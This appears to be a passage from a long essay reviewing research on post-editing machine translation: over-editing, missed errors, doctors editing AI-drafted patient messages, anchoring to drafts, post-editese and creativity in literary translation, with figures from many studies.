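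In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues found a wider gap between human and machine text. They gave 15 professional post-editors English documents with Czech drafts, which came from 13 neural systems and an existing human translation. The human translation looked the same on screen as the others, and the post-editors knew only that a draft might be human or machine work. Zouhar and colleagues compared short strings of characters to measure how similar the edited texts were to the drafts, on a scale where 1 means identical. The human translation scored 0.90, and the machine drafts averaged about 0.75. The post-editors also worked faster on the human translation than on any machine draft.

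The two studies are compatible. The insurance company's systems were trained on the company's own texts, so their drafts were probably closer to what its translators expected, whereas most of the Czech drafts came from general-purpose systems or from versions whose training had stopped early. The Czech editors did respond to quality, since they changed the better text less, but they still edited the professional translation.

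### Do instructions stop unnecessary edits?

Companies and researchers often try to prevent over-editing by forbidding it. Nitzke and Gros quote a 2012 brief that told editors to "avoid over-editing" if the draft was grammatical and readable. They doubt such instructions help much, because over-editing is an abstract idea and translators without training in post-editing may find it hard to lower their usual standards. Koponen and Salmi describe a 2014 study of three trainee translators who worked with the TAUS guidelines. The trainees understood the rules on grammar and meaning but interpreted the rules on style differently, and afterwards said they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes.

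Zouhar and colleagues provide some evidence of what a stricter brief might do. After the first round, they asked 17 other professionals to review the texts and fix only true errors, including errors of style, without applying their own preferences. Among the edited texts they hid two unedited ones, the raw output of one neural system and the human translation. The first-round editors had also worked from these two texts, so the amount of change can be compared between rounds.

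| Text before editing | Similarity after post-editing | Similarity after review |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of one neural system | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Human translation | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The reviewers changed the machine output far less than the post-editors had, and less than they changed some of the texts that post-editors had already corrected. Preferential editing that a better instruction can remove probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.80 and 0.92. If it did, the reviewers should also have changed the human translation less than the post-editors had, but they changed it slightly more.

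The reviewers also graded the errors they found, and the raw machine output got the worst average score of any text, 0.83, against 0.59 for the untouched human translation and about 0.5 for a typical text. They may have fixed serious errors with small, local changes, as a strict brief asks, or they may have left some of the errors they noticed uncorrected. The published similarity scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

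Zouhar and colleagues suggest that expectations played a part. Post-editors expect a machine draft that needs work, while reviewers expect a text that someone has already corrected. The reviewers were also more experienced. Of the 17 reviewers, 14 had translated for at least ten years, compared with only nine of the post-editors. Because the brief, the expectations and the people all changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

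Better drafts could make vague instructions even less useful. *Post-editing*, a chapter in a book from the Hungarian publisher Akadémiai Kiadó, argues that the distinction between light and full post-editing is no longer valid for neural systems, because their raw output already reads like lightly edited text. If so, an editor asked for a light edit will often have nothing to do, and a larger share of the remaining edits will reflect preferences or unstated requirements.

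### How much do editors differ?

Editors given the same instructions can behave very differently. Among the ten translators in De Almeida's study who worked faster than the average for their language, the number of preferential edits ranged from 9 to 95. Even among those working into French, it ranged from 26 to 95 on the same text. She found no clear link between experience and performance, so a developer could not use résumés to identify restrained editors.

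Editors who made few unnecessary changes sometimes also missed many necessary ones. The translator with 9 preferential edits left 60 necessary changes unmade, well above the average for Portuguese. Of the five students in Koponen and Salmi's study, the one who edited the fewest words had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, but also accounted for more than half of the necessary corrections that the group missed.

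When editors receive different drafts, differences in their work may come from the editors or the drafts. To separate the two, Koehn and Germann (2014), in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, had four native German speakers, none of them professional translators, correct machine translations of news stories. Every editor worked on all 500 sentences, and the version of each sentence they received was randomly assigned from four statistical systems. The editors averaged from 3.0 to 9.8 seconds per word, while the averages for the four systems ranged only from 5.4 to 6.4. Koehn and Germann concluded that the choice of editor mattered much more than the choice of system.

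This conclusion holds for time but less clearly for the amount of editing. HTER scores varied about as much between editors (35.2 to 43.1 edits per 100 words) as between systems (35.7 to 43.7). But most of the spread between systems came from one weak system. The other three were only about two points apart, and with drafts of such similar quality, a developer would learn more about the editor than about the system from a single edited text.

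The drafts in that experiment were poor by today's standards. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups of editors who corrected the output of three commercial neural systems (DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation). The texts were English abstracts of research papers on language technology, translated into French. One group was made up of 16 experts in that field, and the other of four people with a background in translation or linguistics, whom Minder and colleagues call translators. Both groups were asked to make the text clear, understandable and acceptable for publication in a French-language journal.

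The experts edited about twice as much as the translators. They made 13.8 edits per 100 words to DeepL's drafts, 19.7 to Systran's and 24.4 to eTranslation's, while the translators made 7.1, 8.5 and 10.6. To find out what the extra edits were for, Minder and colleagues annotated 24 texts that both groups had corrected.

| What happened to the passage | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 52.6% | 44.8% |
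| Error changed but not properly corrected | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Error left in place | 14.0% | 30.3% |
| Correct text changed to another correct version | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| Correct text made wrong | 6.8% | 6.0% |

The experts made 99 changes from one correct version to another, about twice the translators' 49. They also corrected more errors (255 against 194), and their finished texts scored higher for quality (87 out of 100 against 78). Their higher edit rate thus reflected both more taste and more knowledge, and counting edits alone would not have shown how much was due to each.

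Some of the experts' changes could reflect authorship instead of expertise, because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to work on their own papers. An author knows what an abstract is meant to convey and may have firm views on how to put it. The translators' results also call for caution, because they came from a mixed group of only four people and one of the edited texts contained all of the most serious errors.

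Despite the better drafts, preferential edits were about as common as in de Almeida's study. They made up about 24% of the experts' changes and 16% of the translators', compared with 22% in 2013. The classification schemes differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but these results show no sign that editors stop adjusting correct text once machine translation improves.

### When does disagreement show taste?

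Two editors can produce different versions without having different tastes. De Almeida cites Pym's 1992 distinction between binary errors, which have one right answer, and non-binary errors, which have several. A wrong verb ending is usually a binary error, while a mistranslated phrase is often non-binary. In her data, a French draft rendered "this happens" as *produire cela*, roughly "to produce that". Three editors each made a necessary correction, to *ceci survient*, *cela se produit* and *cela arrive*, all of which are good translations.

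These editors agreed that the draft was wrong, which is the most important point for quality. Their different wordings show that French has several ways of saying that something happens. Each editor may have preferred a particular wording, but a single choice is weak evidence of that, since the editor may have settled for the first one that seemed good enough.

Disagreement between editors is better evidence of taste when the draft was already correct, because those who changed it weren't fixing an error. They may still have been following house rules or reading the instructions differently, as with the Finnish forms of "you". Taste becomes a more likely explanation if the same editor makes the same kind of change in texts for other clients, where no rule requires it.

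Editors' corrections may also differ because the text is difficult. Koponen and Salmi report that in a 2013 study of 11 editors, versions varied most where the text was idiomatic or ambiguous. Earlier researchers had argued that passages that everyone translates the same way are easier to process than those translated in many ways. A sentence with five different corrections may simply have been hard to translate into Finnish.

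One of their own examples shows how these causes can combine in a few words. The BBC page promises to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to". Finnish has no equally short way of saying this, and the machine wrote something that meant "unless you ask us to be". All five students saw that this was wrong, and each repaired it differently. Translated back into English, their versions were roughly:

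- "unless you ask us not to publish"
- "unless you ask that we not use it"
- "unless you forbid it"
- "unless you specifically forbid it"
- "unless you ask us without using", which is ungrammatical in Finnish

The first three are different solutions to the same problem, so we can infer little about the students from them. The last is a failed repair. Only "specifically" was an addition that neither the source nor the error required. The student who added it also edited more words than anyone else in the group.

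## Does leaving text unchanged mean approving of it?

Editors usually leave most of a draft unchanged. An editor who leaves a passage alone may have checked and approved it, overlooked a fault in it, or seen the fault and tolerated it because fixing it did not seem worth the effort. A developer therefore can't assume that the editor approved a passage just because they were free to change it and didn't.

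An unchanged passage looks the same whether the editor approved of it, tolerated it or overlooked it. The third editor, who left "after" in the safety instruction, almost certainly overlooked it, because few people would knowingly leave dangerous advice in a manual. The first editor may have liked the passive or put up with it. Finding a fault in an unchanged passage rules out informed approval, but the editor may have overlooked the fault or tolerated it, and the term "missed error" covers both.

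Even professionals often miss errors. The translators in de Almeida's 2013 study failed to make roughly one in six necessary changes. Drafts have improved since then, but editors may now miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Two translations of one editorial

Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, studied how students edit a draft that sounds more natural. They used GPT-5 to translate 18 British newspaper editorials into French twice. For the plain draft, they requested only a translation. For the idiomatic draft, they also requested varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and no calques (phrases that copy an English construction too closely). One editorial's plain draft had *Un changement de paradigme est nécessaire* ("A paradigm shift is needed"), while its idiomatic draft had *Un véritable changement de cap s'impose* ("A real change of course is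 essential").

Twelve master's students then post-edited that editorial, a 594-word piece on the future of the European Union. Six, chosen at random, received the plain draft, and the other six received the idiomatic one. All were native French speakers with extensive training in translation but little in post-editing. They had 110 minutes for a full post-edit and could use the internet, but not machine translation.

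Two experienced translators agreed on a list of errors in each draft, 31 in the plain one and 24 in the idiomatic one. Each then sorted the students' edits separately, using the Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS). Four of its seven categories describe what happened to a listed error, and the other three describe changes to text that had no listed error. The table gives totals for the six students in each group, with a slash between the two translators' counts.

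| MTPEAS category | What the student did | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edit | Corrected a listed error | 53 / 61 | 21 / 24 |
| Incomplete edit | Corrected it only partly | 26 / 14 | 6 / 4 |
| Unsuccessful edit | Changed it but hardly corrected it | 17 / 21 | 10 / 4 |
| Missing edit | Left it in place | 95 / 88 | 103 / 101 |
| Value-adding edit | Improved text that had no listed error | 41 / 36 | 29 / 42 |
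| Unnecessary edit | Changed such text without affecting its quality | 37 / 57 | 46 / 31 |
| Error-introducing edit | Made such text worse | 36 / 30 | 21 / 19 |

The students missed 49.2% of the errors in the plain draft and 70.8% in the idiomatic one, averaged over both annotators. The share they corrected successfully fell from 30.6% to 15.2%. (The paper divides one student's corrections by 31 errors instead of 24. Fixing this changes the 15.2% to 15.6%.) In one passage, the idiomatic draft translated "has horrified European populations", said of a war, with a phrase meaning "has deeply shocked public opinion". Three of the six students did not restore the missing "European".

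The paper's edit totals include missing edits, where the student changed nothing. With those excluded, one annotator's count fell from 210 changes in the plain draft to 133 in the idiomatic one, a drop of 37%, and the other's fell from 219 to 124, a drop of 43%. The number of listed errors fell by only 23%.

Most of the drop was in changes to listed errors. Both annotators counted 96 of these in the plain draft, but only 37 and 32 in the idiomatic one. Changes to text without a listed error fell much less, from 114 to 96 by one annotator's count and from 123 to 92 by the other's. These made up nearly three quarters of all changes to the idiomatic draft, compared with just over half in the plain draft. Students who received the better-sounding text still edited it, but their edits were less likely to address a listed error.

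Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the fluent wording too much, or that the restructured sentences were harder to compare with the English. They also wonder whether a draft that needed less rewriting was more monotonous to edit and made the students less vigilant. They did not measure trust, effort or boredom, so these are only hypotheses.

The two drafts also contained different errors. The second prompt told the model to avoid calques, which may be among the easier errors to spot, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot on average. The number of missed errors per student rose only from about 15 to 17. If the only difference had been that the idiomatic draft lacked seven errors that every student would have noticed, the missed error rate would have risen to about 64% even with students just as vigilant.

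The study used twelve students, one text and one language pair, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Individual students missed 26% to 81% of the errors in the plain draft and 54% to 88% in the idiomatic one, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

### Reading order changes optional edits

Students also missed about half of the errors in an earlier experiment. In *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues asked 20 translation students to edit a machine translation of a magazine article of about 540 words to publishable quality. The neural system DeepL had produced the French and Italian drafts in February 2020. Translation professors had marked 52 errors in the French draft and 42 in the Italian one.

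The experiment tested whether it matters which text an editor reads first. The software showed either the source sentence or its translation, and the student had to click to see the other. Each student edited half of the article in each condition.

| Average result | Source shown first | Translation shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Optional changes per word | 0.051 | 0.043 |
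| Seconds per source word | 6.60 | 6.42 |

Only the difference in optional changes, about four over the whole article, was statistically significant. The layout of the screen affected how much acceptable text the students left alone, but had no clear effect on how many errors they corrected. If a developer collected edits through two such layouts, one group of editors would seem to approve of more of the draft than the other.

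Students who saw the translation first spent an average of 57.8 seconds on a segment before opening the source. Screen recordings showed that most had started their research or edits by then, and some had finished the segment. Someone who works this way can approve a sentence as good French without knowing whether it is a faithful translation. But the students who saw the source first did not correct more errors than the others, so reading the source is not enough to catch errors.

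Better drafts can lead to better finished texts even when editors correct a smaller share of the errors. Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment with the same source text but replaced Google's statistical translation with its neural one. The students who edited it corrected a smaller share of the errors than in 2014, but their final versions contained fewer errors.

### Do professionals miss errors too?

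Results from students may not apply to professionals. Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, compared the eye movements and keystrokes of 30 translators employed by the EU and 30 students as they edited the same sentences. Competence affected how people recognized and corrected errors.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested professional translators by planting errors in the drafts they edited, which avoids most arguments about whether an unchanged passage was faulty. Twenty-four translators edited social media posts and biomedical abstracts that a neural system had translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The 13 planted errors included swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a deleted negation. The six translators who worked without any help edited only 44% of the planted errors. All six dealt with an unwarranted addition,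 but none fixed any of the three wrong acronyms in one document.

The other 18 translators saw possible errors highlighted by one of three methods, and they edited 60% to 63% of the planted errors. One method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, yet the six translators who used it edited only 60%. In one abstract, the source reported no significant differences between groups, but the altered translation reported significant ones. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected this error. Two of the methods highlighted it in both languages, but only five of the twelve translators who used them corrected it.

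Translators left some errors in highlighted words, even though the highlights showed them where to look. They may have checked the words without recognizing the errors, or stopped paying attention to the highlights. Several complained that the highlights often marked correct text, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

Translators working into Italian edited more than twice as much of the draft with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. In a statistical model of the edits, whether a segment was left untouched depended significantly on the individual translator, and Sarti and colleagues call that choice "highly subjective". Each combination of language and method had only three translators, so individual habits could account for some of the differences between groups.

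Minder and colleagues' 2026 study of French abstracts shows how hard it is to tell an overlooked error from a tolerated one. The translators left 37% of the passages with an error unchanged, and the subject experts left 19%. Minder and colleagues offer two explanations for the translators' lower edit rate. The translators may have followed the usual guidelines and made only the changes they considered necessary, or they may have lacked the knowledge to see the errors. The second explanation fits the terminology errors better. The translators' finished texts had an average of 2.6 such errors and the experts' had 1.6, and a translator who recognized a wrong term would have little reason to leave it in a text meant for publication.

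Of the 337 edited abstracts in the full collection, 13 had no changes. Those 13 drafts were probably not all flawless, because even the best system's drafts averaged 4.5 terminology errors in the sample that the researchers checked by hand.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from medicine, where many doctors now receive AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 such drafts. Four of them contained serious errors:

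- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

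Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message but left the error in. An edit to one part of a draft therefore doesn't prove that the person checked the rest.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. This suggests they mostly overlooked the errors rather than tolerated them. Many probably sincerely approved of what they sent, but their approval was not evidence that the advice was sound. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine.

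The doctors were not writing to real patients, and they may behave differently at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. A dataset of edited messages would leave out the drafts that doctors ignored, possibly including many of the worst.

Newer drafts may still need substantial correction. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which a tool compared AI drafts with real replies. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026), the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. But such a comparison estimates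 how much editing the drafts need, not how much doctors would do.

Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Doctors who check their own dictation know what they meant to say, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. According to the same review, omissions may be harder to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. The blood clot and the missing "European" are both omissions.

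In the randomized trial *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, instructors also corrected most of the errors in AI-drafted feedback. However, errors were rare, and the researchers examined only a small sample.

Sometimes the reviewer cannot check the draft. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that writes up medical visits, one doctor assumed the notes were accurate even for visits in languages the doctor did not speak.

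### Time pressure, pay and fatigue

Researchers often blame missed errors on time pressure, low pay or tiredness, but they have rarely tested these explanations. Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload among the possible causes but measured neither. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* says that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure but does not test this.

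Low pay per word gives translators a motive to tolerate small faults. One professional in the study by Sarti and colleagues complained that post-editing is often poorly paid and leaves translators less in touch with the text. The complaint doesn't show that this translator, or anyone else, left errors in because of low pay.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The students in the 2026 fluency study had about 11 seconds per word, nearly twice as long as a translator expected to edit 5,000 words in an eight-hour day, but they still missed at least half of the errors. Extra time helps only if an editor uses it to check passages that seem fine.

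Translators can work fast and still be careful. In the study with planted errors, the fastest third of the translators changed 3% to 11% of the text, depending on the language and document type, while the others changed 9% to 23%. Yet Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the edits improved the text, so much of what the fast translators left alone probably did not need changing. However, these translators chose their own pace, and a client's deadline might have a different effect.

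There is even less evidence on fatigue. In the study by Volkart and colleagues, students corrected a larger share of the errors in the second half of the article than in the first, by 7.6 percentage points. If they worked through it in order, this is the opposite of what fatigue would cause. But the two halves contained different errors, and 540 words is short compared with a day's work. To measure these effects properly, researchers would have to give similar editors the same drafts under randomly assigned deadlines, rates of pay or working hours.

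### How much does an unchanged passage reveal?

Suppose a draft has 1,000 passages and 30% of them are faulty. The editor changes half of the faulty passages and 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, though several of the studies found that editors changed a similar share of faults.

| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Sound passages | 70 | 630 | 700 |
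| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 unchanged passages, 150 are faulty, or 19%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result without the table:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.15}{0.78} \approx 0.19$$

Before seeing what the editor did, we would have given each passage a 70% chance of being sound. If the editor left it alone, that chance rises only to 81%. A change is stronger evidence, since it raises the chance of a fault from 30% to 68%. Even so, 70 of the 220 changed passages were sound before the edit.

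Now suppose that a better system produces a more fluent draft in which only 23% of the passages are faulty, but the editor misses 70% of those faults. These figures roughly follow the 2026 fluency study, in which the number of errors fell by about a quarter. The editor now leaves 161 faulty and 693 sound passages unchanged, so 19% of the unchanged passages are faulty. The draft has improved, but an unchanged passage is no more likely to be sound than before. Changes have also become a worse guide to errors, because 77 of the 146 changed passages, or 53%, were already sound.

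A second editor would help, but probably less than a simple calculation suggests. In the original example, if two editors missed faults independently, only about 12% of the passages that both left alone would be faulty. But editors tend to miss the same faults. In the study with planted errors, six professionals missed a wrong acronym, and a seventh would probably miss it too.

The calculation also does not measure taste. The 630 sound passages that the editor left alone include some the editor liked, some the editor barely noticed, and some the editor would have reworded if the instructions had allowed it. If a developer rewarded a model for every unchanged passage, almost one reward in five would go to a passage with a fault.

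## How strongly does the draft shape the edited text?

Even when editors change a draft, the result may differ from what they would have written on their own. The first editor of the safety instruction replaced "after" with "before" and kept the rest of the sentence. Given only the German, the same person might have written "Switch off the device before cleaning it". The passive in the edited text would then come from the machine draft rather than the editor's preference.

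Anchoring is the influence of a draft on what the editor then writes. The term comes from psychology, where a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Translation researchers usually speak of priming, meaning that wording an editor has just read comes to mind more easily. Unlike the number on the wheel, a draft contains useful information, so an editor who stays close to a good one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

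### Translating with and without a draft

To measure anchoring, researchers need to know what people write without a draft. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, hired 48 professional translators online, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. All translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, on subjects such as schizophrenia and the 1896 Olympics. They translated some sentences from scratch. For the others, they received a Google Translate draft from March 2012, which they could accept, edit or delete. The researchers assigned the drafts at random.

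The translators worked faster with a draft in all three languages. Crowd workers compared the translations of each sentence two at a time and ranked the edited ones higher, though the evidence for this was weakest in German.

Green and colleagues then calculated the edit distance between Google's version of each sentence and every translator's final version. In all three languages, the edited translations were significantly closer to Google's than the unaided ones were. Because the assignment was random, the draft must have caused the difference. Still, the translators who edited a draft often arrived at wording that was neither Google's nor that of the unaided translations. The paper gives the statistical tests but not the average distances, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

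These results suggest that anchoring does not necessarily lower quality. But the raters judged single sentences, each shown beside a reference translation, so they could hardly have noticed repetitive vocabulary or a flat style over a longer text.

In *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) made a similar comparison with a neural system and 30 Chinese translation students. The edited translations were as fluent and accurate as those written from scratch. The students were significantly faster with a draft on specialized texts (a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual), but not on promotional brochures.

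Jia and colleagues removed six students' translations because screen recordings showed that the students had used machine translation for the whole text when they were supposed to translate from scratch. Without recordings, such cases would go unnoticed and make edited and unaided texts look more alike than they are.

### Do edited translations keep traces of the machine?

Some researchers claim that edited translations keep measurable traces of the machine draft, which can affect style even when the translation is accurate. They call these traces post-editese, after translationese, the features that distinguish translations from texts originally written in the same language.

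*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) uses four measures to look for such traces. The first, lexical variety, is the number of different words divided by the total. "The device must be switched off before the cleaning" scores 8/9, or 0.89, because "the" occurs twice, while "Switch off the device before cleaning it" scores 1. The second, lexical density, is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which is 3/9 in the first sentence and 3/7 in the second. The third is the difference in length between source and translation, divided by the source length. Toral expected translations made without a draft to differ more in length from the source.

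The fourth measure concerns the order of word classes, such as a noun followed by a verb. Toral trained one language model on word-class sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language. Perplexity (PP) is a number that rises when a model predicts a text badly. For a translation $T$, the score is

$$D = \text{PP}(T, \text{LM}_{\text{source}}) - \text{PP}(T, \text{LM}_{\text{target}})$$

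A low $D$ means that the sentence structure resembles the source language more and the target language less.

Toral applied these measures to three existing collections of translations. The table shows how far edited and raw machine translations fell below translations from scratch on two of the measures.

| Texts | Lexical variety: edited | Lexical variety: raw | Word-class score: edited | Word-class score: raw |
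|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English news | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.8% | −33.7% |
| English–German news | −1.8% | −3.6% | −11.3% | −32.3% |
| Spanish–German news | −1.3% | −5.9% | −8.6% | −20.7% |
| English–German subtitles | −3.9% | −10.9% | −6.3% | −18.7% |
| English–French subtitles | −1.2% | −6.0% | −2.0% | −11.1% |
| Chinese–English news | −4.8% | −7.0% | −3.3% | −3.1% |

In nearly every comparison, the edited text lies between the raw output and the translation from scratch, as anchoring would predict. In the first five rows, the edited texts kept 19% to 70% of the machine's shortfall in lexical variety and 18% to 41% of its shortfall in the word-class score. These shares can't be calculated for the last row because its raw output came from a different system than the drafts people edited.

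The other two measures gave less consistent results. Edited texts had lower lexical density than translations from scratch in all six comparisons, but in three of them the density was lower than in the raw output too, so the editors can't simply have inherited the low density from the draft. Edited texts were also closer in length to the source in five comparisons, but not in the English–French subtitles.

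Toral also points out flaws in the collections. For the European news, the human translators worked from the Czech originals, while the machines translated German, English or Spanish versions. For the subtitles, professionals edited the machine drafts, but volunteers translated from scratch. Editors in both collections did light post-editing, so they may have kept the machine's wording because of their instructions. The Chinese–English news provides the best evidence, because professionals did both the translation and the editing, and they did full post-editing. The edited texts still had almost 5% less lexical variety than the translations from scratch.

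### Why do some studies find no difference?

In a 2017 experiment that Toral describes, Daems and others asked translation students and colleagues to identify which Dutch translations of English news were edited machine drafts. Neither the participants nor a program that used 55 linguistic features could do so. Scourneau and De Faria Pires mention conflicting results in several later studies, sometimes within the same study.

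The conflict probably arises partly because the effect is small. A 1% to 5% difference in lexical variety can show up reliably in an average over hundreds of sentences and still be too small to identify a single edited article, since translators differ from one another by more than that. Daems and colleagues may therefore be right that nobody can recognize an edited text, even if Toral is also right that edited texts differ on average.

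Whether a study finds post-editese also depends on what it measures. In 2025, Schumacher compared texts that students had edited from neural machine translations with texts they had translated from scratch. According to Scourneau and De Faria Pires, the edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and a sentence structure closer to the source, but about the same lexical density and average sentence length.

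The type of translation system also affects the edited text. In Toral's subtitle data, texts edited from neural drafts had a less varied vocabulary than those edited from older statistical drafts, but their word order was less like that of the source language.

Drafts from large language models (LLMs) could leave fainter traces in the edited text. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties with the output of six LLMs and two older neural systems. The human translations were less literal than those of every system, but recent LLMs had narrowed the gap. If a draft is already close to what the editor would have written, even strong anchoring will leave little to measure. Fainter post-editese would therefore not prove that editors had become more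 independent. LLM drafts do still influence the edited text, since differences in vocabulary between the two GPT-5 drafts in Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment remained after the students' editing.

### Does a draft make translators less creative?

Literary translation is a harder test for editors, because a literal version of a joke or metaphor often fails. In *Creativity in translation*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) had four literary translators work on a science fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut, two into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated one half from scratch and edited a machine draft of the other, with the halves swapped between the two translators for each language. The drafts came from neural systems trained on novels. Five other literary translators then reviewed the edited version, the version from scratch and the raw output in their language, without knowing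 which was which.

Two annotators had marked 185 places in the story that called for a creative solution, such as metaphors, puns and invented words. The reviewers recorded a creative shift wherever a translation departed from the original image or idea instead of reproducing it. They also gave penalty points for errors, from 1 for a minor error to 15 for a critical one, and kudos for exceptionally good solutions. The story has 2,548 words, so the score was

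$$\text{creativity} = \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{185} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{kudos}}{2548}\right) \times 100$$

The table gives the reviewers' averages for Catalan and Dutch, in that order.

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82 / 79 | 31 / 75 | 43 / 41 |
| Edited | 65 / 63 | 66 / 221 | 33 / 25 |
| Raw machine output | 15 / 26 | 416 / 528 | −8 / −7 |

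The same translators produced fewer creative shifts and more serious errors when they started from a draft. The reviewers were surprised to learn that the same people had worked on both versions. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2020, produced the same ranking but was limited to Catalan and a single reviewer.

The researchers also calculated HTER scores for both halves of each translator's work, comparing the unaided half with a machine translation the translator had never seen. All four translators stayed closer to the machine translation when they edited, by about 7 and 8 edits per 100 words for the Catalan translators and about 14 and 19 for the Dutch ones. One Catalan translator made 52 edits per 100 words to the draft, but the same person's unaided half differed from the machine translation by 59. A high HTER score therefore doesn't show that the draft had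 little influence on the editor, because the draft may simply have been far from anything the editor would have written.

Three years later, *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) found no such loss of creativity with a stronger model. Four literary translators translated excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* from English into Italian, partly from scratch and partly by editing drafts from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a smaller Mistral model trained on fiction.

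| Version | Share of creative shifts | Creativity score | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited from GPT-4 | 0.32 | 26.5% | 64 |
| From scratch | 0.30 | 25.5% | 116 |
| Edited from Mistral | 0.30 | 24.9% | 87 |
| Edited from GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 20.1% | 120 |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Castaldo and colleagues multiplied the share of creative shifts by an automatic quality score. That score hardly varied between versions (0.83 to 0.85), so errors barely affected the result. But the formula can't explain the whole change. In the Vonnegut experiment, the share of creative shifts alone fell from about 0.44 to 0.35 in Catalan when translators had a draft, whereas with GPT-4 it did not fall.

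Castaldo and colleagues suggest that more fluent drafts constrain translators less. But they did not score the raw drafts, so an editor who accepts an inventive phrase from GPT-4 gets the same credit as one who invents it. Equal creativity scores could therefore occur even if the drafts strongly anchored the translators. With only four translators and one novel, the small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

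One of their examples shows that editors can ignore a draft's phrasing. GPT-3.5 had produced a stiff, literal translation of a line about a boy who no longer wet his bed: *non aveva bagnato il letto da molto tempo*. The editor changed it to *era da un pezzo che non bagnava il letto*. The translation from scratch had the same idiomatic phrase, except for the word *da*.

### Changed wants or unspent effort?

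Suppose the first editor would have written a command if there had been no draft. Reading the draft may have changed what the editor wanted, making the passive seem the natural way to phrase the instruction. Or the editor may still have preferred a command but not thought it worth rewriting a sentence that was already safe. The edited text is the same in both cases.

The interviews with literary translators contain hints of both. The translators felt "primed or conditioned" by the draft, and one compared it to a corset. One expected readers to find the edited and unaided versions identical, which suggests that this translator had not knowingly settled for less. But the translators also described thinking "this is all right" and accepting wording that was not really their own, which is closer to satisficing.

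The time translators took is evidence that they did not stay close to the draft simply to save work. They spent an average of 220 seconds on a paragraph when editing and 216 when translating from scratch, although they typed less than half as much when editing. The Dutch translators took longer to edit than to translate, yet their edited text stayed closest to the machine's. They may have put their effort into repairing errors and had little left for style. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest another reason, that the Dutch translators were new to post-editing and may have felt obliged to preserve the machine's wording. If so, they were neither persuaded by the draft nor saving effort.

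Green and colleagues' experiment can't separate the explanations either. Its translators worked for a fixed fee, and a timer submitted their text after three minutes without typing, so they had reason to save effort. But the suggestions could also have changed what they considered a good translation.

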